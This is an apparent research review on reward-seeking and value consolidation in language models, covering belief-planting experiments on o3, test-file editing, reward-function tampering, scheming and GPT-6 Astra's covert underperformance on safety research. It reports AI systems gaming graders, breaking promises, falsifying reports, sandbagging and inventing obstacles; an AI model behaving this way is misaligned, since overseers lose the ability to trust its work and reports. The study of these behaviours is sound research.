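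o3's written reasoning sometimes helps show whether the model is trying to satisfy a grader. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to elicit actions aimed at a grader, the o3 versions took such actions in 39–42% of attempts but wrote about graders in 30–32%. Some of those actions must have come without any written mention of a grader, so the written reasoning is not enough to identify them all.

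Researchers could also put a false claim about the grader in the prompt and see whether the model acts on it, but capable models may recognize this as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users against the grader in the prompt because it thought the real graders would reward that.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Before the test began, the researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They used another language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, that presented a false claim as fact. They then trained o3 to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

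Most of the claims were about harmless choices of coding style. The choices were whether to build a Python list with a step-by-step loop or a compact expression called a comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop.

If o3 learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may still be trying to help users, having inferred that users like them too. In a similar case from early experiments, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

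To prevent this, the documents set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = R(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) − R(G<sub>¬f</sub>, D<sub>f</sub>)

- f is one style, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is the alternative.
- G is the grader and D is the other party. The subscript is the style that each prefers according to the documents.
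- R is the share of the copy's programs that use style f.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is +30 percentage points and the model is following the grader. If the percentages are reversed, the gap is −30 and the model is following users. A model that tends to use comprehensions regardless might use them in 90% of programs in both copies, which gives a gap of zero.

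The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The researchers averaged over styles using the difference in log-odds instead of percentages, because the use of a style that already appears 95% of the time can't rise by more than five percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

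They first tested the method on models for which they knew the right answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

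On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training, and that this version learned its intended preference least well. This explanation is plausible, since the training did move the model toward users. But it means the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at identifying whether the model ultimately favours users or the grader.

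### What happened to o3

The researchers took four versions of o3 from early to late in the run. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and both directions, and gave them 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these evaluations put the model in a compromising position, such as deciding whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

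Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the grader's lead over users, over leadership and over the law grew during training. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on one test involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on programming exercises where the model used tools and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

The researchers take the flat gaps between the other parties as a sign that o3 hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. But the same pattern could also appear if later versions simply learned the documents better, because that would increase the effect of any existing preference for the grader while leaving a gap near zero almost unchanged. The researchers examined this explanation, as well as whether longer reasoning gives later versions more chances to recall the documents, and concluded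 that neither accounts for the increase.

The same method can test whether o3's honesty depends on the grader. In one evaluation, the model needs a particular editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the necessary access rights, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the task. The researchers trained one copy to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another to believe the reverse. They made about 300 attempts for each of these figures:

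| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by almost 70 in the late version. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

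The late version of o3 was already breaking the promise at about the same rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. But a copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty usually kept its word, even though the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only this copy might have concluded that the model was honest.

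Safety training might have changed these results. In the forum discussion of the researchers' summary, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader expected safety training to give OpenAI's preferences more weight. The reader also noted that gpt-oss-120b leaned toward the grader despite its safety training, so such training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency.

### Models trained to cheat

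Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had separately trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the originals.

For comprehensions on short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit them. Kimi's smaller gap is harder to interpret, because Kimi is a Chinese model and may have no particular regard for OpenAI's leadership or its graders.

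This is the best evidence that training caused the change, because the researchers could compare each model with its original. The o3 result comes from a single run.

Both results also depend on the documents changing only the intended beliefs. When one setting was repeated five times with overlapping sets of documents, the results varied by only four to six points, so chance variation is probably small, and side effects are a bigger worry. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn things if it scored too well on a benchmark. Kimi sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened, and did badly because it believed it was no longer clever enough.

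### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 during a course on AI safety, in which the effect did not appear. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 is a good model for this purpose because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published versions from before and after RLVR.

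One possible reason is that OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning on o3 than the institute used on Olmo. If reward-seeking develops gradually, Olmo's training may have ended too early for it to develop.

The earlier stages of Olmo's post-training could matter too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that remarks about being tested became more common when the model learned from examples, nearly disappeared during preference tuning, and increased again with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to make Olmo think more about tests, but a model can notice that it is being tested without caring what the tester wants.

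EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, once they have learned to cheat, gpt-oss models cheat on new programming problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. Olmo might resemble Qwen in this respect.

The method may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the settings were wrong. Models often recalled the false claims when asked directly but not while programming. vigji also trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas the o3 experiments changed all the weights. That difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adapters worked on gpt-oss-120b.

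The null result would be stronger evidence if the same documents produced a large gap in an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader. For now, it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't undermine the finding about o3.

### Seeking reward and gaming a specification

People often describe all of this as "reward hacking", which mixes up different things. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates behaviour that scores well in an unintended way from behaviour that comes from reasoning about the score. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, gives an example of each combination:

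| Behaviour | Specification gaming | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points and never finishes the race | Yes | No |
| A model considers faking its test results but decides that the grader would probably notice | No | Yes |
| A model fakes its test results because it expects a higher reward | Yes | Yes |
| A model solves the task without thinking about the grader | No | No |

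The program that steers the boat has no concept of a grader. Language models can game a specification in the same way. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a rule that explained some examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After reinforcement learning, the models instead listed the right answer for each train, which satisfied the automatic checker. This behavior alone doesn't show whether they were thinking about the checker.

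Turner's term "reward optimizer" is stricter than either, since such an agent has to choose reward over the task when the two conflict. The model that decides not to fake its results may be a reward optimizer, or it may care about both the task and the grader's opinion.

Reward-seeking also covers models that want approval only as a means, for example to avoid retraining that would change their goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly seek approval for its own sake. To test this, researchers could change a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals. If the model wants approval only as a means, it should stop trying to please graders it believes have no such power. Nobody has yet shown which kind of reward-seeker o3 is, and one researcher who studied its reasoning thinks we can't tell.

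### Turner's defence and forecasts

By 2025, so many language models were gaming their specifications that people asked Turner whether reward had turned out to be the goal after all. Turner replied that the 2022 essay was about agents that want the reward signal itself, and that a model that writes the expected answers into its program has only found an unintended way to pass the tests. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means, or wanting reward for its own sake.

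Turner's main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattering users about their politics and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, without having trained it to tamper with such code.

Turner reports 8 edits to the reward function in 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 in 32,768, about 0.14%, and in 7 of these the model also altered tests in a way that hid the change. Turner is right that tampering was very rare, even with the higher number. But a model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials, so learning to game simpler tasks had some effect. The experiment also used an older and weaker model than o3.

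Turner made two forecasts. The first is that nobody will publish a credible result showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without the task done to the task done without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The preference comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that tell the model to maximize reward.
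- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The second forecast is about whether such a preference could arise without the influence of stories about AI. It would fail only if the first forecast failed and there was further evidence that the stories weren't responsible. That evidence could be a similar result in a model that had never been trained on text about AI, the same behaviour after researchers had reliably removed the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or a credible analysis showing that reinforcement learning alone was the cause.

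Stories in the pretraining data can affect how a model behaves. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents that merely discuss whether Anthropic's model Claude cheats can make it cheat more or less. But all the o3 versions shared the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why later versions followed the grader more. Reinforcement learning may still have strengthened an idea that came from the stories.

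The o3 results don't refute the first forecast. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise and left the task undone 91% of the time. This resembles a preference for reward over the task, but keeping a promise is also reasonable for its own sake. More importantly, o3 did what it thought the grader would reward and didn't try to change how the grader worked.

Other cases come closer to the third condition. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Meinke mentions models that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and attributes this to reward-seeking because nobody had rewarded such break-ins during training. These are single incidents, though, and the forecast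 requires a consistent preference across many tasks.

That last condition also makes the forecast narrower than the question people usually care about. Turner accepts that an agent can optimize for reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it predicts will score best. A model that lied whenever it predicted that lying would score well, but never touched its reward function, would not contradict the forecast, even though its developers couldn't trust it.

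The 2022 essay's claim that reward is not the goal by definition still holds. If it were, o3 would have followed the grader from the start, and Olmo's training would have had the same effect as o3's. The essay's empirical prediction holds up less well. Reinforcement learning made beliefs about reward much more important to o3, which Turner's later correction about pretraining allows for but the original argument did not.

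### A value that depends on the situation

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, because a model's reward-seeking may depend on context. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in programming tasks that resemble its training.

On this view, reward-seeking could be one more context-bound value. Reinforcement would have strengthened thoughts about the grader where they helped, mostly in graded programming tasks, and similar situations would now activate them. A reader who replied to Turner's 2025 defence had a similar impression. They doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thought it wanted to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of programming.

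Some measurements on another model fit this. Readers of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* pointed to a report on Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model was aware of a grader. These signs were concentrated in certain programming environments and were weaker in ordinary use than in training. Suppressing them mostly changed the model's superficial habits of style and presentation.

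The o3 data are less clear. The gap varied between evaluations, as expected if only some situations activate the value, but it may also have varied because o3 remembered the documents better in some evaluations than in others. If the value is bound to context, the context isn't very narrow, since the same pattern appeared for quotation marks, promises and regulatory reports.

A model could even have several such values. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that a model might learn that graders check for one thing in some settings and something else in others. Training it to be honest in the first settings would then do little for its honesty in the second.

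However, a model that pursued reward in every context could also ignore graders in some situations. If it predicted that a private conversation wouldn't be scored, it would have no reward to pursue there. So if o3 ignored graders in casual chat, that wouldn't show that its interest in reward was bound to context.

A better test would keep the belief about grading the same and change only the setting. Researchers could train a model to believe that the same grader scores programming, medical advice and casual conversation, and that the grader rewards short answers in all three while users prefer long ones. They would also have to check that the model recalls this equally well in each setting. If the model sought reward everywhere, it should favor the grader over users to about the same degree in all three. If it did so only when programming, its reward-seeking would be bound to context.

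## Larger models and more varied training: predictions about consolidation

Testing whether one model favours the grader equally in every setting would show only how that model behaves. To predict how later systems will behave, we need to know what happens to context-bound values as developers build larger models and train them on more kinds of task.

### Rival forecasts

Some researchers expect consolidation to rise steadily with capability. The best-known evidence is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which reports that larger language models answer questions about their preferences more consistently. Ruthenis's defence of wrapper-minds leads to a similar expectation about more varied training, since each new kind of environment penalizes habits and side interests that work only in the old ones.

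Others expect values to consolidate mainly when a system can examine and rewrite them. In Turner's story about the diamond AI, the values stay separate through long training and merge only when the AI edits itself. Nesov likewise thought that early AI systems might have vague goals and settle on definite ones later. If this is right, measurements on models like today's could show little consolidation for years and then stop being a useful guide.

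The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein expects no such trend. He argued in a 2023 essay that smarter systems tend to be less coherent, because a system that can do more things has more ways to vary. In an informal survey included in the essay, people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence, and tended to rate the more intelligent ones as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence because it measures opinions, and because we know far more about the contradictions in human lives than in the lives of ants.

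### Which motivations training selects

We can reason about these forecasts using Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, which treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, or computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern's influence is how much the probabilities of the AI's actions would change without it. Training gives more influence to patterns that cause behaviour leading to their own selection. To predict which patterns an AI will end up with, we therefore have to estimate how strongly training favours each one and how likely the network was to contain it in the first place.

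A motivation, in this model, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds that could all earn the highest possible reward in a simple training process:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only if it is selected, such as a huge number of paperclips years from now, so it behaves well during training to keep its influence.
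- A kludge is a mixture of motivations that each cover part of the training and together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

A kludge can consist of context-bound values, so shard theory's prediction is compatible with perfect performance in training. But Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect more general motivations. Suppose an AI enters a new training environment for which it has no suitable narrow motivation, but it can work out what would score well. A general motivation, such as wanting reward, leads it to the high-scoring action, and the update strengthens that motivation. The same thing happens in the next new environment, while narrow motivations get updates only from their own part of the training.

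The argument weakens if developers use only a few kinds of reward. A company might score all its programming tasks with test suites and everything else with one grading model. An AI could then earn full reward with one motivation for each kind of grader. A thousand more programming tasks would add little pressure to consolidate, because the motivation for passing tests already covers them. Narrow habits are also quicker to use than reasoning from a general goal, which makes training more likely to keep them.

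Mallen and Shlegeris also distinguish context-dependent motivations from sparse ones. An AI that always wants to pass faulty tests has a sparse motivation, which shows only when a test is faulty but might have the same weight everywhere. A context-dependent motivation has no weight outside its context. They mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating on programming tasks but behaved well in chat. Even scheming might depend on context. Claude 3 Opus schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and to avoid causing harm in others, though it may have cared about both throughout.

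Developers also select models by testing them before release. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward in the current task accepts, and the developers retrain it. A schemer declines, because it would lose influence later if it accepted. Better testing could favour models with good values, but also models that pursue one hidden aim across training, testing and use.

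### A shared strategy against local ones

Meinke's toy model, in *Physics of RL*, turns part of this argument into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. The expected reward in an environment is then:

R = p s + (1 − p) l

- p is the propensity, the probability that the model reasons about reward.
- s is the reward-seeking skill, the average reward when it does.
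- l is the local skill, the average reward when it relies on what it has learned about this particular environment.

Training changes all three. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), much as in Reflection's equation for Beam. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and more slowly as it nears the maximum. Meinke uses "learnability" to mean the speed at which something improves. Transfer is how much an update in one environment also changes the model's propensity or skills in others.

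When training uses a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill in two ways. It can start with a large advantage that the local skill is slow to close, or it can start with no advantage and improve fast enough to pull ahead.

A simplified case illustrates the effect of adding environments. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts everywhere. At first this raises its average reward by 0.2, but the local skill closes the gap at a steady rate over 100 updates, after which the two approaches do equally well. Each update in an environment adds p(1 − p)(s − l) to the log-odds of reward-seeking there, and half as much in every other environment. Local skills don't transfer at all. If every one of N environments gets an update in each round, the log-odds rise per round by:

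ΔL = (1 + (N − 1)/2) p(1 − p)(s − l)

If we treat these changes as continuous, the results after 100 rounds are:

| Number of environments | Share of attempts with reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 25 | 94% |
| 30 | 98% |

The jump is sudden because a strategy that becomes more common also gets reinforced more often. Reward-seeking that starts at 1% passes 50% with 21 environments, but it would need about 200 if it started at 0.1%. Meinke found a similar relationship in the full model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

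The result in this example depends on how well reward-seeking and local skills transfer between environments. If reward-seeking didn't transfer, its share would end at 1.1% however many environments there were. The same would happen if local skills transferred just as well as reward-seeking, because the push toward reward-seeking would grow but the gap would close sooner by the same factor. Meinke also simulated environments that differ from one another, and more variety again led to more reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred no worse than the local skills.

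Nothing in the mathematics is specific to reward. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too. Checking one's work or asking what the user is trying to achieve might also transfer. The mathematical model therefore gives a reason to expect general strategies from varied training, but it doesn't predict which ones. The same reader doubted that reasoning about reward would help if the trained model still needed the local skill to do the task, since it could improve that skill instead.

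Meinke calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that neither skill helps the other. To test the model, Meinke proposes training language models on tasks where reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, then measuring how far the reasoning and the skills spread to tasks outside training.

### Varied training at fixed compute

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Like the Price equation, it concerns traits that become more or less common during training, but it is meant to identify and measure the training pressures responsible. The researchers verified it across several training pipelines and models.

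The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the example above, every environment got 100 updates, so adding environments made the whole run longer. With a fixed total of 2,500 updates, a developer could give 25 environments 100 updates each or 250 environments ten each. In the second case, each local skill closes only a tenth of the gap, while the shared strategy keeps most of its advantage because it still gains from training in all 250 environments.

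The direct way to test this forecast is to train copies of one model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments. An accurate account of why traits changed in past runs doesn't confirm the forecast by itself. The existing comparison between o3, which became more reward-seeking, and Olmo 3, where vigji found no such effect, can't replace the test because the two models differ in size, pretraining and amount of reinforcement learning as well as in task variety.

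### When two motivations score equally well

Reflection's equation leaves the proportion between two behaviours unchanged if they earn equal rewards and are the only options. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, showed that this no longer holds when the model can also fail.

Suppose a model completes a programming task because it wants to help in 20% of attempts and because it wants a high score in 10%. It fails in the other 70%. Both motivations earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. In Geodesic's model, an update changes the score that determines each option's probability by an amount proportional to:

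probability × (reward − average reward)

This is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for wanting to help and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for wanting a high score. Both gain, but the more common one gains more. By the time failures have fallen to about 2%, the model wants to help in 90% of attempts and wants a high score in 8%. The ratio has grown from two to one to about eleven to one, even though both earned the same reward.

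The initial proportions therefore matter a great deal, and so does luck. When Geodesic simulated small batches of attempts, runs with identical starting points often ended with different winners. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward function can evaluate only the motivations a model tries during training.

A behavior's early lead is less secure when a competing behavior earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first, but with enough further training it learns to cheat.

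Geodesic's model covers one task, so it doesn't predict whether the same motivation will become dominant in every kind of task. If wanting to help is the stronger motivation at the start in all of them, training could make it dominant throughout, and the result would look like consolidation. If wanting to help starts out stronger in conversation but wanting a high score starts out stronger in programming, and little of what is learned in one transfers to the other, the same process would make the trained model's motivations differ more sharply between contexts.

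### Preference surveys of larger models

*Utility Engineering* tested consistency by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a formula for the probability that a model chooses A over B:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

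- μ is an outcome's average utility.
- σ measures how much that utility fluctuates from one answer to the next.
- Φ converts the result into a probability. It gives 50% for 0 and about 84% for 1.

If a model's choices follow a single scale, the fitted utilities predict them well. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, and these models also had fewer circular preferences among three outcomes. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models had them in fewer than 1% of triples.

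These are large effects, but the method makes a model choose an option even when it has no preference, and a consistent way of breaking ties looks the same as a value. For example, a program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never have circular preferences, and the formula would fit it perfectly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised this problem in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues also let the model answer that it had no preference, it usually gave that answer.

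Consolidation also requires a model to weigh its values the same way in different contexts. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language and wording of their questions and found that the rankings changed little, but every version was a survey. The priorities a model reports in a survey may differ from those it acts on while repairing a program. The results support a steady rise in the consistency of models' stated preferences, which could happen without any change in how the models act.

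### Errors that don't add up to a goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026), of which Sohl-Dickstein is a coauthor, measured what models do when they get things wrong. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, they don't push in any particular direction. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error:

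error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

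They tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often just as incoherent as smaller models, or more so. These results give some support to Sohl-Dickstein's forecast and suggest that failures on long, difficult jobs may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

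The measure can mislead, though, because it is a ratio. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, so its incoherence is 25%. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so its incoherence is 50%. The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, yet it counts as more incoherent because its squared bias fell by a larger factor than its variance.

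Variance also doesn't measure whether values are bound to context. A model could weigh comfort against candour differently in support chats and software tests but be perfectly predictable in each, so repeating the same question in the same context would show no variance. A model with one fixed set of preferences could still give varying answers because it makes random mistakes in arithmetic. *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can therefore both be right, since the first measures the consistency of stated choices and the second measures the randomness of errors.

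### Capable models that tell contexts apart

Greater capability might help values stay separate, because more capable models are better at recognizing which situation they are in. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) suggests that this already limits one kind of misbehaviour. Models that seek high scores tend to meet the literal criteria of automated graders with little regard for the task's purpose. They do this less when people judge the work, perhaps because they can distinguish human from automated grading and the habit has become tied to the latter.

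Puria warns that removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training data could therefore backfire. The model would still earn high rewards for following instructions to the letter. But if it could no longer connect this behaviour with automated grading, it might learn a general habit and follow people's instructions the same way. Values would then spread across contexts because the model lacked knowledge about graders. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome.

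Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, describes a sharper division in two leading models of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Yudkowsky's experience, the part that talks to users and apologizes for failing to follow instructions did not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began.

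According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, Evans guesses that most sophisticated action by language models comes from the characters they adopt, such as the helpful assistant. But he thinks reward hacking may be a sign of some motivation to maximize reward that isn't fully integrated into that character.

These are impressions rather than measurements, but if they are accurate, models that can do a day's skilled work still haven't consolidated. That counts against the forecast that consolidation rises steadily with capability, and it fits both of the other forecasts.

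### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

OpenAI reported a more carefully measured case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks, framed either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

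One explanation is that the model has a context-bound value, a reluctance triggered by something in the description of the work but not by similar programming described differently. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, as it might if training had strengthened a link between such cues and low effort.

The model might instead be applying one ethical view consistently. The drop was associated with its ethical doubts, and some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors. Someone who thinks it is wrong to help an AI escape oversight will be reluctant to write code for that purpose but willing to write the same code for another. The framing would then change what the model believes its work is for, without changing its values. The students in the smoke experiment could likewise have had fixed values but different beliefs about whether there was a fire.

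The secrecy is harder to explain this way. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right, but the model did worse work without saying so. We would expect a model that valued honesty highly in every context to object openly. This model may value honesty less in some contexts, but it may also value it little in all of them, or have learned that refusals score badly.

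To tell these explanations apart, researchers could describe an equally troubling purpose without mentioning safety research, for example by asking for the same code as part of a commercial product. A model with a single ethical view should be just as reluctant. They could also give the model safety research it has no ethical objection to. If its work still got worse, the "safety research" label would be the trigger. OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

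### How far good behaviour spreads

If values were already well consolidated, teaching a model to behave well in one field should improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that called for them in 12 fields. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant earns reward for retracting the claim.

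These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

The most informative version used only health conversations for the 5%. That model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in programming and deception in written reasoning. When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations. Overlap between the training and the tests therefore can't fully explain the effects. Models with the broader training also resisted harmful prompts better and kept more of their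 good behaviour after further training on bad medical advice.

The same researchers found much weaker links between alignment evaluations when they compared existing OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. A model that ranked high on one evaluation was only slightly more likely to rank high on another, with an average correlation of 0.107. This was more than chance would produce, but lower than the 0.14 that Newcomb found among boys at a summer camp. The comparison is loose, since the boys' figure concerned one trait and these evaluations cover many. Still, a correlation this low suggests that whatever the evaluations have in common accounts for only a small part of the results.

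In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own training data. It worked on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, but the results were much weaker on two newer models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that the models had less room to improve. The experiment can't rule out that newer models keep their values more separate, but they don't draw that conclusion.

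Anthropic's experience has been less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, writing in December 2026 about the priorities of the company's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two companies' findings are compatible. Scores can rise by an average of nine points across 53 evaluations even if behaviour doesn't change in many situations, and a team that studies a model's failures will mostly see those situations. OpenAI also rewarded good behaviour in realistic and deliberately difficult situations, which may teach more general lessons than other kinds of character training.

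Researchers could measure how much of what a model learned carried over by dividing its improvement outside health by its improvement within health, on tests of equal difficulty. This would give a fraction like the one for the child and the juice, which a count of improved evaluations can't provide. They could then add fields to the training one at a time and repeat the experiment on models of different sizes. If consolidation rises with capability, the fraction should be higher in larger models trained on the same number of fields.
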